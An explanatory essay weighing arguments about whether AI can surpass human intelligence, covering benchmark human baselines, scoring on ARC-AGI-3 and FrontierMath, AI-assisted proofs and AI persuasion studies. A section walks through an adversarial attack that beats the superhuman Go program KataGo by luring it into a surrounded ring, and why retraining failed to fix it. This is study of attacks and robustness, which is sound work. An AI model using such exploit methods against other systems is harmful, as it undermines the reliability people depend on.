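People are far below the ceiling set by the difficulty of finding exact solutions. In 2006 mathematicians used computers to find the shortest tour of 85,900 points on a computer chip and prove that it was the shortest, which nobody could have done by hand. A delivery company doesn't even need the shortest route. Quick methods usually find one that is only a few percent longer, and saving a little fuel on every trip adds up. The difficulty of exact solutions would cancel the advantage of a cleverer mind only in special cases, such as when a nearly perfect answer is worthless.

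Chaotic systems impose a different limit. In the weather, small errors in today's measurements grow until the forecast is useless. If the error starts at *e*, doubles every *d* days, and ruins the forecast when it reaches *T*, the forecast is good for

*d* × log₂(*T*/*e*) days.

Suppose the error doubles every day and *T* is 1,000 times *e*. The forecast is then good for about ten days. Instruments a thousand times more precise would add only another ten days, and a more intelligent forecaster with the old instruments would do no better than this formula allows.

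But the formula does not take human ability into account. Satellites and faster computers have given weather forecasters several more days of useful warning since the 1980s, so forecasters were not at the limit then. A fair coin is different, because a child who gives heads an even chance is already predicting it as well as anyone can without measuring the toss. To show that people are at the limit in some subject, one has to show that they could not improve at it as the forecasters did.

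### Intelligence and its surroundings

Chollet, whom MIRI was answering, began from the "no free lunch" theorem, which holds that no problem-solving method does better than random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. For example, if all eight sequences of three coin tosses are equally likely and the first two tosses are heads, the third is as likely to be tails as heads, so no method of predicting it beats guessing. Chollet concluded that there is no such thing as general intelligence.

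MIRI replied that the no-free-lunch theorem assumes all sequences are equally likely, which isn't true of our world. A real coin that has landed heads a thousand times in a row will probably land heads again, and someone who notices this will predict better than someone who doesn't. MIRI added that the theorem applies to both octopuses and people, so it doesn't rule out differences in ability as large as the one that let people, but not octopuses, walk on the Moon.

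Chollet mainly argued that a mind can't be separated from its body, upbringing and environment. He doubted that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive for more than a few days. Children who grow up without human company never fully acquire language, and a clever person raised in the jungle is "but a hairless ape". He concluded that improving the brain alone would achieve little, just as speeding up the conveyor belt alone doesn't increase a factory's output.

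MIRI responds to the point about children by arguing that evolution relies on whatever is always present. The part of the brain that handles vision needs light during childhood to develop properly, but if one child in ten had grown up in darkness, we would probably have evolved to develop normal vision without it. The same reasoning applies to human company. And even if a mind needs some experience, it doesn't follow that it needs a lot. People learn to drive cars and fly aeroplanes within months, although their distant ancestors did neither.

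Chollet is right that surroundings matter. The astronauts who reached the Moon depended on centuries of physics and on hundreds of thousands of workers, and no human brain could have got there alone. But a new AI system doesn't start in isolation, because its makers can give it much of what people have written and computers to run its programs.

Chollet's argument is mostly about how fast machines will improve, and he didn't claim that human intelligence is the limit. In passages that MIRI quotes, he expected civilisation as a whole to create AI more intelligent than any single human, perhaps over centuries. He denied that such a machine could build a better one by itself, any more than a single human could.

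The computer scientist Boaz Barak agreed with part of this in *On the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (2017). He expected an algorithm to reach an IQ of 300 soon, or whatever the highest possible score is, but thought that intelligence alone rarely gives anyone much influence. His example was William James Sidis, a child prodigy who entered Harvard at eleven and later worked in minor clerical jobs. Sidis's life is evidence about the link between intelligence and influence, but not about how intelligent a mind can be. Barak also thought that a simulated population of ordinary people would speed up scientific discovery if it were larger and faster than the real one.

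### Levelling off

Caplan's second reason for doubting superintelligence, given on Econlib, was that self-reinforcing processes eventually level off. He expected that even if clever creatures could repeatedly make themselves cleverer, each gain would be smaller than the last.

Suppose he is right, and that the first improvement adds *g* to a machine's ability and each later one is *r* times as large as the one before, with *r* below 1. The total gain from endlessly many improvements is then

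*g* / (1 − *r*).

If the machine starts at 100 on an imaginary scale and *g* is 10, it levels off at 120 when *r* is 0.5, at 200 when *r* is 0.9, and at 1,100 when *r* is 0.99. Caplan's statement is true in all three cases, so it gives no way to tell which one we are in. A reader called jsalvatier made the same point on Econlib, writing that the process will stop eventually but need not stop anywhere we would think of as reasonable.

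Chollet argued that science improves itself, since discoveries lead to better tools for making discoveries, yet its progress is only linear. In his view, physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as it had in the previous half-century. He argued that as knowledge grows, researchers need longer training and specialize more narrowly, which slows this self-improvement.

Boaz Barak disagreed, arguing that scientific progress has been accelerating, with quantum physics helping people build computers that in turn help them do physics. MIRI broadly accepted that recent progress has been linear, but blamed human bureaucracy and expected a single well-organised machine to do better. MIRI offered no evidence for this, though it may be true. MIRI also pointed out that the world economy has grown exponentially, which disproves the claim that self-reinforcing processes never grow that way.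 But economic output is a poor measure of intelligence, and it has grown partly because there are more people.

Chollet's claim that science progresses linearly, even if true, doesn't imply a limit, because anything that improves linearly will pass every finite level if it continues for long enough. Slow progress makes an intelligence explosion less likely and delays greater-than-human intelligence, but a limit would require progress to stop, and neither Chollet nor Caplan gives a reason why it should stop near the human level.

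### Learning from human examples

Another argument is that training on human data can bring a machine up to the human level but not beyond it. Language models learn mainly by predicting text that people have written. A system trained to imitate people is most successful when its output is indistinguishable from theirs, and a perfect imitation of a person would perform only as well as that person.

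In 2024 Edwin Zhang and colleagues used chess to test whether a model can outperform the people it learns from, an effect they called "transcendence". They trained a model to predict the next move in games from the website Lichess, using only games between players rated at or below a cap. The training data did not label moves as good or bad, and the model did not search ahead. When the cap was 1,000, the model played at a rating of about 1,500.

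A model trained to imitate human players can outperform them by choosing the moves it predicts are most likely, rather than reproducing the players' mistakes as often as they made them. Suppose that each player finds the best move in some position 60 percent of the time, and that the other 40 percent is spread over many different mistakes. A faithful imitator would also find the best move 60 percent of the time, but a model that always picks the most common move would find it every time, because it is in effect taking a vote among the players.

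Voting doesn't help when most voters make the same mistake, or when none of them has any idea of the answer, as with a disease nobody knows how to cure. "Transcendence: Generative Models Can Outperform The Experts That Train Them" (2024) reports that chess models trained on games by players rated up to 1,000 or 1,300 played better than those players. It found no comparable gain with a cap of 1,500, and attributes this to a lack of variety in those games. Because a rating of 1,500 on Lichess is only that of an average player, the experiment showed that imitators can surpass their teachers, but not that they can surpass the best humans.

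Imitation could still take a machine beyond any individual in another respect, its breadth of knowledge. A commenter replying to DragonGod listed subjects he was good at, including software and linear algebra, and a longer list of subjects he knew basically nothing about, from chemistry to political campaigning. Other people know most of what any one person doesn't. A machine that only matched a good expert in each field would know far more than any one expert, and might combine ideas from fields that no single person has mastered together.

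Machines also do not have to learn only from human examples. AlphaGo Zero used none, and MIRI saw no strong reason why a more general system should not surpass people at reasoning and science in the same way. Language models began to combine human examples with other training. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported taking a model trained on human text and training it further on problems with checkable answers, without showing it any worked solutions at this stage. The model's score on a mathematics competition for American school students rose from about 16 percent to more than 70 percent.

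Researchers at Tsinghua University soon questioned whether such training taught models anything new. They found that, given enough attempts, models without the extra training could solve the same kinds of problem, and sometimes more of them. This suggests that the training had mostly made success more reliable. But they studied fairly small models and short training runs from early 2025, so the result is weak evidence about where longer training would lead. In mathematics and programming, a machine can at least check its answer without a person who already knows the right one.

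### The argument from being human

Pereira (2017) argues in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* that if superintelligent minds were going to be common, we should expect to find ourselves among them, but we are human.

This is an example of anthropic reasoning, in which people draw conclusions from existing as the kind of observer they are. Suppose 95 percent of people have one variant of a gene and 5 percent have the other, but you don't know which variant is common. If you learned that you had variant A, you would reasonably guess that A was the common one. The general principle, which Bostrom named the self-sampling assumption, is to reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in some suitable group.

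Animals make this principle awkward, because there are far more of them than of us. If every conscious creature counts equally, a random observer should almost certainly expect to be something other than a human. Pereira therefore weights each mind by how much conscious experience it has, so that a person counts for more than a mouse. With this change, his argument has three premises:

1. If anyone creates one superintelligent AI, many will follow.
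2. Those minds would together have most of the conscious experience that ever exists.
3. Since our own experience is probably typical, most experience is probably not superintelligent.

He concludes that we will probably not create superintelligent AI.

A numerical example makes this reasoning look extremely powerful. Suppose that superintelligences, if they ever exist, will have 999 of every 1,000 units of experience, and that all other experience will be at about our level. The probability of finding ourselves at our level is then 1 in 1,000 if they will exist and 1 if they won't. Someone who began by giving superintelligence an even chance should reduce that to about 0.1 percent, without any evidence about computers.

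Pereira claims much less, because each premise might be false. For example, superintelligent machines might not be conscious, and then they wouldn't count. He finds this unlikely, since he sees no obvious reason why computation in a machine should produce less consciousness than the firing of neurons. There might also be few of them, if people use most of their computing power for something else.

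The weakest step is the sampling. Pereira defends it with an example from the philosopher John Leslie, in which experimenters give emeralds to three people in one century and to five thousand people in a later one. If you receive an emerald and don't know which century you are in, you should bet on the later one, because five thousand people will win that bet and only three will lose. But the later recipients are guaranteed to exist in Leslie's example, whereas we are trying to find out whether the later minds will exist. The same reasoning could have led a Roman to conclude, wrongly, that the human population would never reach eight billion.

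Some philosophers also think we should give extra weight to hypotheses on which more observers exist, since each observer is another chance for us to exist. In the example above, this multiplies the odds of superintelligence by 1,000, which exactly cancels the reduction. But this rule also has strange consequences, such as letting someone conclude without any empirical evidence that the universe is probably enormous. Since philosophers disagree about which rule to use, the argument should have only a small effect on anyone's probability.

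The argument also wouldn't show that intelligence can't exceed ours. Pereira says that it identifies no particular obstacle, and that people might destroy themselves first. In that case, a greater intelligence would still have been possible.

### A prediction about forecasting and persuasion

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they make the testable claim that there are few real-world tasks on which AI can far outperform people, as it does in chess. They argue that machines win at chess largely because people are slow, and that speed doesn't matter much for most work. In other areas, they argue, the outcome depends so much on chance that nobody can do much better than people already do.

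They call this unavoidable part "irreducible error", and for forecasting it has an exact meaning. Suppose an event has a true chance *p* of happening, and someone forecasts a chance of *q*. If the event counts as 1 when it happens and 0 when it doesn't, the average squared error of the forecast is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *q*)².

A perfect forecast eliminates the error from misjudging an event's probability, but not the error from the randomness of the outcome. If the probability is 0.6, a perfect forecaster has an average squared error of 0.24, while someone who always says 50 percent has 0.25, which leaves hardly any room for a superior mind to do better.

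However, the first term depends on what the forecaster can find out. Suppose half of these events really have a 90 percent chance of happening and the other half a 30 percent chance, which still averages 60 percent. Anyone who can tell the two kinds apart has an average error of only 0.15. Error that looks irreducible may therefore be reducible in ways nobody has learned yet.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They applied this particularly to teams of humans, and especially to teams with simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". They admitted that both predictions need to be more precise, because it isn't clear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as impatience.

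In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critic calls some of their predictions on these two subjects "now-falsified or soon-to-be falsified". The best evidence on persuasion comes from results that Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported in June 2026. In Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of AI Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg says that they compared AI with professional canvassers and world championship debaters, who were competing for bonuses of £1,000. The AI was reliably more persuasive, and it was nearly three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

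These were trained people with a good reason to try hard, so the comparison group fits the prediction, but the task does not. People lose nothing by changing their minds in a debate, and they often give to charity because they want to. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made this objection to an earlier study, in which an AI tried to persuade people to give up a £20 bonus to charity, so they did not invent it to escape the new result.

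The result counts more heavily against Narayanan and Kapoor's reason for the prediction. If professional persuaders were already close to the limit, the AI should not have raised nearly three times as much money as they did. Hackenburg's team found that the AI's advantage came from providing more factual information, faster than any person could. When they restricted the AI to human speed and message length, the advantage disappeared. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that speed is people's main weakness, but it counts against their view that speed is irrelevant in most areas, because speed mattered in persuasion.

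The forecasting evidence comes from Metaculus, a website that holds a forecasting cup every few months with a prize fund of about $5,000. Participants estimate the chances of events such as a military coup in Thailand, usually weeks or months ahead. An AI system called Mantic came fourth in the Fall Cup that ended in January 2026, ahead of 99 percent of the human competitors. No AI had placed as high in a major general forecasting tournament before.

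Fourth place is excellent, but it doesn't refute the prediction. Most entrants in an open contest are not trained forecasters, and the prediction was mainly about teams. A group's combined forecast is usually more accurate than most of its members' own forecasts, so a system can beat nearly all the individuals and still lose to the group. The cup also covers more than geopolitics. Even a win would leave some doubt, because luck plays a large part in a single season. A fair test would match the system against a trained team with simple tools on several hundred geopolitical questions, with both sides agreeing beforehand on how large a lead would be meaningful.

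The claim about persuasion will be harder to settle. Researchers can't ethically try to talk people into seriously harming themselves, so they will have to use small losses, such as a forfeited bonus. Narayanan and Kapoor have already said that such tests don't necessarily show whether AI can persuade people to do something dangerous.

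## When a test result shows that an AI system outperforms people

The doubts about the persuasion and forecasting results were mostly about who the people were and what they were trying to do. Similar doubts apply to any test on which a machine beats people. A result is good evidence of superhuman performance if it meets six conditions:

1. The claim says which group of people the machine outperformed.
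2. The people and the machine had comparable time, tools and reasons to try hard.
3. The machine had not seen the questions or their answers before.
4. The scoring accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones.
5. Someone other than the machine's maker ran the test.
6. The test can register scores above the human one.

The first two require a human baseline, which is people's measured score on the same test. In a 2025 position paper, Kevin Wei, Patricia Paskov and colleagues reviewed 115 studies with such baselines. They judged that the usual methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to show how much people and AI systems differ. The kind of people tested can vary even within one paper. *VISTA* (2026), which describes software that helps AI models with visual games and puzzles, uses three tests. Its human scores come from first-time players among the general public on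 one test, 106 people from a recruitment website on another, and 16 adults with university degrees on the third.

Participants also drop out, and nobody knows how they would have done. *H-ARC* (2024), a study of people solving grid puzzles online, lost so many that it reports the average score as a range, which was 56 to 69 percent on the harder half of the puzzles. Yet nearly every puzzle was solved by at least one participant. A machine that scored 75 percent would beat the average participant but fall far short of the participants' combined result.

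A small lead may also be luck. If someone answers a proportion *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of the score is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

A score of 80 percent on 100 questions has a standard error of 4 points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of nearly 6. A five-point lead over people on a test of that size is therefore very weak evidence that a machine outperforms them. Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language model benchmarks in *Measuring What Matters* (2025) and found that only 16 percent used statistical tests to compare results.

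### What "humans solve 100%" means

One of the more detailed comparisons is *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded. It describes a test made of small turn-based games on a grid of coloured squares. Players get no instructions and must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. According to the abstract, humans can solve 100 percent of the games, while the leading AI systems scored below 1 percent in March 2026.

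These two percentages measure different things, and the 100 percent is not any one person's score. About ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. People can solve every game in the test because the foundation revised or discarded the others.

Individual players did much worse. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that all ten players finished one of the 25 public games, but only 2 of 14 finished another. Across the public games, players succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 percent. The private games used for scoring are harder. However, the typical failed attempt lasted about six minutes of the twenty or more that players had, so more persistent people would probably have finished more games.

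Earlier versions of the test had the same ambiguity. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* puts the average person's score at 60 percent, although at least two people had solved each task. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* reports no known case of a person scoring 100 percent on the tasks used to rank AI systems.

An AI system's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on how many actions it takes. For each level it completes, it gets

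min(1.15, (*h*/*a*)²),

where *a* is its number of actions and *h* is the human baseline. (The formula printed in the paper squares the cap as well, which would allow 1.32, but the text gives 115 percent.) The baseline is the upper median of the people who completed that level, so if four people did, it is the third-lowest number of actions. A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 percent, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 percent.

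Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15 and so on up to 5/15. A system that matches the baseline on the first four levels and fails the last one gets 10/15, or 67 percent. A system that finishes all five with twice the baseline number of actions gets 25 percent. No game can score above 100 percent, and the final score is the average over all games.

momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, complained that this method punishes anything below the human level and prevents anyone from measuring performance above it. The complaint about measurement is correct for the headline score. A system gets 100 percent for matching the baseline on every level, and it gets the same for using half as many actions. This is a test ceiling, above which differences in ability do not show. But the foundation also records the number of actions, which has no such ceiling.

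### Two scores on the same day

In September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent on the same private games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the difference to the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game. With the Standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it chooses to write after each move. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compress long histories so that they still fit.

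The two scores also came from different reasoning settings, but this hardly affects the comparison. At the highest setting, Astra scored 62.7 percent with the Standard harness and 98.6 percent with the adapter. At "none", it scored 35.2 percent and 96.7 percent. Astra therefore did worse on the Standard harness mostly because it lacked memory of its own work.

Scores from the Standard harness are better for comparing models because it treats every company's model alike. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent, still far above Sol's score.

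The adapter seems to make the comparison with people fairer, since a human player doesn't forget her reasoning after every move. With the adapter and the highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average.

This result meets most of the six conditions. The foundation ran the test itself, on private games, and said who the people were. Time and effort are harder to compare. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that the scoring doesn't penalize internal computation, so a model can think for any length of time before each move. The people earned $5 for each game they finished and nothing extra for using fewer moves. The 99.9 percent run cost about $340 per game, while each person cost about $13 per game before bonuses. OpenAI may also have trained Astra on similar games, which outsiders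 can't easily rule out.

There is good evidence that Astra learns these games in fewer actions than a typical member of the public who completes them. There is much less evidence about how it compares with the best players. The foundation recorded the best first attempt at each level, but its published comparison uses the median. The foundation also says that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world, and it does not claim that Astra is artificial general intelligence.

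### High scores without a human score

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress. Astra scored 97.6 percent on it in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds this to 98 percent and says the model has reached the ceiling. There is no matching human score, so any comparison with people is a guess. Almost any single mathematician would surely do far worse, because the problems come from many specialised fields and one problem can take an expert weeks. But a panel with a specialist for every problem might do very well, and mathematicians wrote the problems.

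Epoch AI tested people on easier FrontierMath problems in 2025. Eight teams of mathematicians spent four and a half hours on 23 problems and solved 19 percent on average. OpenAI's o4-mini, a fairly small model, solved 22 percent. That was more than the average team solved but less than the teams' combined result of about 35 percent, which counts every problem that at least one team solved.

Sometimes the test itself is wrong. In SWE-bench Verified, AI systems try to fix 500 real software faults, and automatic tests check whether each fix works. In February 2026 OpenAI reported an audit of 138 problems that its models often failed. At least 59.4 percent of them, or 82 of the 500 problems, had faulty tests that reject correct fixes, so a programmer who fixed everything correctly could score as low as 84 percent. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems.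 A model that reproduces the expected fix from its training data can pass a faulty test that a better programmer would fail, so the less able of the two may get the higher score.

### How a weaker judge can recognise a stronger performance

People may be able to verify that a machine is better than everyone at a task, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Anyone with a pencil can confirm in a minute that 83 × 97 = 8,051, but finding those two factors from 8,051 alone takes longer.

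The rules of a game determine who wins, so even a beginner can count the score at the end of a Go game between two players far stronger than she is. Ten straight wins would also be hard to explain as luck, because a machine equal to its opponent would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of winning ten games in a row.

In mathematics, a proof assistant called Lean can check a proof if the theorem and every step are written as code. A small program called the kernel either accepts the whole proof or rejects it. This removes the need to trust the AI model that wrote the proof (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The kernel would also accept a correct proof of the wrong statement, so a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. A mathematician also has to judge whether the result matters.

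Forecasts can be scored once the outcomes are known, but comparing forecasters can take a lot of questions. In the earlier example of an event with a 60 percent chance, a perfect forecaster did only slightly better on average than someone who always says 50 percent. On a single question, her squared error is 0.09 lower than the other forecaster's if the event happens and 0.11 higher if it doesn't. Her lead averages 0.01 per question, with a standard deviation of about 0.1. It takes about 380 independent questions of this kind before her average lead is twice its standard error.

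A laboratory can test whether a compound kills bacteria without knowing why an AI system suggested it. One success is weak evidence if the system made many suggestions. If 100 compounds are all useless but each has a 5 percent chance of passing a test by accident, about five will pass. If a second laboratory repeats the test on those five, the expected number of accidental successes falls to 0.25. Replication therefore filters out most accidental successes, although it may take months, and drug trials take years.

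These methods fail when the judge's opinion is the only way to evaluate an answer. TechSpot gives creative work and ethical questions as examples, and the same is true of history and business strategy. People can still vote for the answer they prefer, but they may pick the more persuasive one, and machines are already very good at persuasion. Partial checks can also mislead, because a program can pass every test its users thought of and still contain a security hole that none of them would notice.

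### Sixty-eight open problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of unsolved problems, and AI companies have used them to show what their models can do. Their announcements usually leave out the failures. When OpenAI said in the summer of 2026 that Astra had solved ten open problems, eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* noted that the company hadn't disclosed how many others it had tried, what the failed attempts had cost, or how much human guidance the model had received. The article called for testing on a set of open problems chosen in advance, with every failure counted.

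*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), which Epoch AI published on September 1, presents 68 conjectures that were open in August. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks Erdős problems, chose them from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty. A solution to each had to merit a paper in a high-level journal. An AI system gets one attempt at each conjecture, with at most $300 and 72 hours of working time, and must prove or disprove it in Lean. It has a library of 476,000 mathematics papers but no internet access.

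Astra, one of the five systems that Epoch tested, solved 2 of the 68 conjectures, or 3 percent, within the fixed budget. Attempts outside that budget brought the total reported in September to five. By October 29 the total had reached 17, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), largely because OpenAI released a single set of proofs. This total shows how fast the field is moving, but it can't be compared with Astra's result because it includes conjectures solved by anyone, with any amount of money and with or without AI.

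This set meets several of the conditions unusually well. No proof of any of the 68 conjectures was known in August, so a model trained before then could not have memorised one. Epoch ran the tests itself, and a separate program checked that each proof matched the trusted statement. Scores also have plenty of room to rise.

Only a human baseline is missing. The human score is zero by construction, because Bloom chose only problems that people had failed to solve. ARC-AGI-3 has the opposite bias, because the foundation chose only games that people could finish. Neither test measures how people would do on questions chosen without regard to their past performance.

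A fairer comparison would give mathematicians the same three days per problem. Nobody has tried this, but they would very probably solve none of the 68, since experts already know these problems well and usually spend months on work of this standard. If so, Astra's 3 percent was superhuman under those conditions. A percentage alone is therefore little evidence of whether a system outperforms people, and even a high score can be lower than an ordinary person's.

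### OpenAI's proofs and who has checked them

OpenAI has made a false claim about Erdős problems before. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at the company, said that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems. Bloom's website had listed them as open only because he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found solutions that others had already published. The literature search was impressive, but it wasn't evidence that a machine had outperformed mathematicians.

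The claims made in 2026 are much stronger. On September 8, OpenAI said that its AI agents had settled a question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about ninety years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smoothly moving fluid that follows these equations can reach infinite speed in a finite time. According to OpenAI's proof, it can if a smooth outside force pushes it. The question is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each, and the institute's official statement of the problem allows such a force.

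Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* reported in September that Lean had confirmed the proof, but that probably no person had verified all 166 pages. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, the institute said on September 11 that the problem had "apparently been settled". The institute's rules require a solution to have been in print for two years and to be generally accepted, so a final verdict will take a while.

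On October 6, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* says that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and that many, but not all, of the proofs were in Lean. This time the results can be compared with the number of problems given. The 372 groups amount to about 9 percent of 4,000, but that isn't a success rate, because a group may cover several problems and some results are only partial progress. People still have to read the manuscripts without Lean proofs, and experts will need years to read 722 papers.

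People have checked at least one AI proof the traditional way. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that nine mathematicians, including Bloom and the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, verified an OpenAI model's disproof of a conjecture by Erdős about distances between points in the plane. Their check is better evidence than a company's announcement, but it covers only one result.

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, working with the company's model, Claude. He released 17 million lines of Lean code. According to Hindustan Times, the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's shared library, and the organisation that develops Lean certified both the formal statement and the proof the next day.

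A second article, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why*, says that nobody outside the team had yet reported checking the statement. The first article quotes the certificate and gives its date, so the second probably overlooked it. Alpöge admitted that he did not fully understand the parts that Claude had worked out. The same day, he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed a Navier–Stokes result with no outside force, but nobody else could fully check it because they had not released a file of numerical data that a key step depends on.

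The Riemann proof is very likely correct if the certificate is sound. The forced Navier–Stokes proof is probably correct too. But checking a proof in Lean doesn't show how much of the work a machine did. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI's paper describes the result as the output of mathematicians and AI models working together. Alpöge says that he chose the approach and that Claude then far outpaced him. Both proofs are therefore stronger evidence of what people and machines can do together than of what a machine can do alone.

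### What no one has done and what no one could do

When an AI system solves an open problem, it doesn't follow that no person could have done so with the same effort. Every new theorem in a mathematics journal is something no one had proved before, and most come from mathematicians who are not among the greatest in history. When Epoch AI introduced another set of unsolved problems, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, it asked how much effort people had previously put into the ones that AI systems had solved. A solution is not very surprising if three people had each spent a weekend on the problem, but it is much better evidence if hundreds of specialists had spent decades on it.

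Navier–Stokes is in the second group, so it is a real achievement. TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem* reports that it took roughly 10,000 agents working for 88 hours, or about 880,000 agent-hours. At 2,000 hours a year, a person would need about 440 years to work that long. An agent may get much more or much less done in an hour than a mathematician, so this is only a rough indication of scale. OpenAI's researchers estimated that the work cost millions of dollars, enough to pay a good-sized team of mathematicians for a year.

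OpenAI says it also helped the agents by moving in more from other problems, giving them its solution of a related problem, the Euler equations, and passing the most useful ideas from one group to another. Buckmaster and Alpöge had also been working on the full problem with AI help. According to Scientific American, OpenAI's solution followed a similar method to theirs, though the company denies having seen their work. If two people with AI tools were already using a similar method, it is hard to argue that only OpenAI's agents could have solved the problem.

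Knowing which question to ask is part of the achievement too. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes a report that two other models had also solved one of Astra's ten problems once people asked them to try it. Someone who hears that a problem has been solved knows that a solution exists and can be found, which Astra's users did not know. The other models may therefore have failed to solve it earlier only because nobody had asked them to.

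Finding out what people could do with equal resources would require giving them those resources, and nobody will pay for that experiment on problems of this size. Comparing people and the system over equal time is much easier. No group of people could have settled the Navier–Stokes question from scratch in 88 hours. This result is good evidence that OpenAI's system beats any human team at research mathematics with a four-day deadline, at least on the problems the system solved. The claim that it has ideas no person could ever have needs quite different evidence, and it isn't clear what that would be.

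### Beating a superhuman Go program

A system can also be better than people nearly all the time and still lose to them. The Go program KataGo plays far better than any professional. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it. The attacker won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at settings where KataGo is superhuman, even though amateurs could easily defeat the attacker.

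The attack worked by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger to the whole ring until it was too late to save it. People could also use this trick. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, won 14 of 15 online games against a KataGo program without computer help during the games.

Amateurs beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals beat amateurs. A rating can't represent this cycle because it places every player on a single scale. It is also based on results against the opponents a player happens to meet, and almost none of KataGo's opponents know the attacker's strategy.

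Suppose a program wins 99.9 percent of its games against ordinary opponents but only 5 percent against those who know a trick for beating it, and that one opponent in 10,000 knows the trick. Its average win rate is then 99.89 percent, which barely reflects the weakness, although anyone who learns the trick can win 19 games out of 20. The average is the right figure for someone who wants a strong practice partner, but someone who had bet a large sum on the program would care more about the worst opponent it could face.

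Retraining has helped only partly. KataGo's developer added positions with such rings to its training, which made the original attack much less effective. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested this repair and two others: repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a program with a different kind of neural network. Each repaired program still lost most of its games to an attacker trained against it. One attacker won 91 percent of its games against the version of KataGo trained on ring positions.

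Human professionals have blind spots, but someone who loses to a trick will usually watch for it in the next game. The Go program KataGo doesn't learn between games, so it can lose in the same way until someone retrains it. Most tests of AI systems report only an average score over a fixed set of questions, which wouldn't reveal a weakness like this. To show that a system reliably outperforms people, testers would have to pay people to look for ways to beat it, give them time to practise, and publish the worst results along with the average.

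## From particular tasks to general intelligence, and from present systems to future ones

Even a Go program that nobody could trick would provide no evidence about whether machines can run a hospital. People often conclude from test results that a system that beats humans at many tasks has greater general intelligence than humans. They also conclude from rising scores that later systems will reach levels no system has reached yet. Each conclusion needs an assumption that connects it to the test results.

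### Smarter without a single scale

Kelly's main objection to the idea of superhuman AI is that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no meaning. On The Technium, he challenges the reader to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel, which nobody has a scientific way to do. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which people cannot do. He thinks we wrongly imagine intelligence as a single quantity, like loudness, when minds differ more as symphonies do, in pitch and melody as well as volume.

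One mind can still be superior to another without a single scale. If a machine does better than a person on every dimension, it makes no difference how anyone combines the dimensions. Suppose an expert and two machines take three tests, with these invented scores out of 100:

| Task | Expert | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | 50 | 90 | 60 |
| Translating | 70 | 80 | 75 |
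| Planning research | 80 | 30 | 85 |

Machine B beats the expert on all three tasks, so it scores higher overall however much each task counts. Machine A has mixed results, so whether it is smarter than the expert depends on how much each task counts. If the tasks count equally, A and the expert tie at 66.7. If proving theorems counts for half and the other two tasks for a quarter each, A wins by 72.5 to 62.5. If planning research counts for half instead, the expert wins by 70 to 57.5.

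Kelly is therefore right about systems like Machine A, but his objection doesn't apply to systems like Machine B. He also predicts that AI will exceed us in many dimensions but that "no one entity will do all we do better". That prediction is meaningful, and it would be false if Machine B's lead extended to everything people do.

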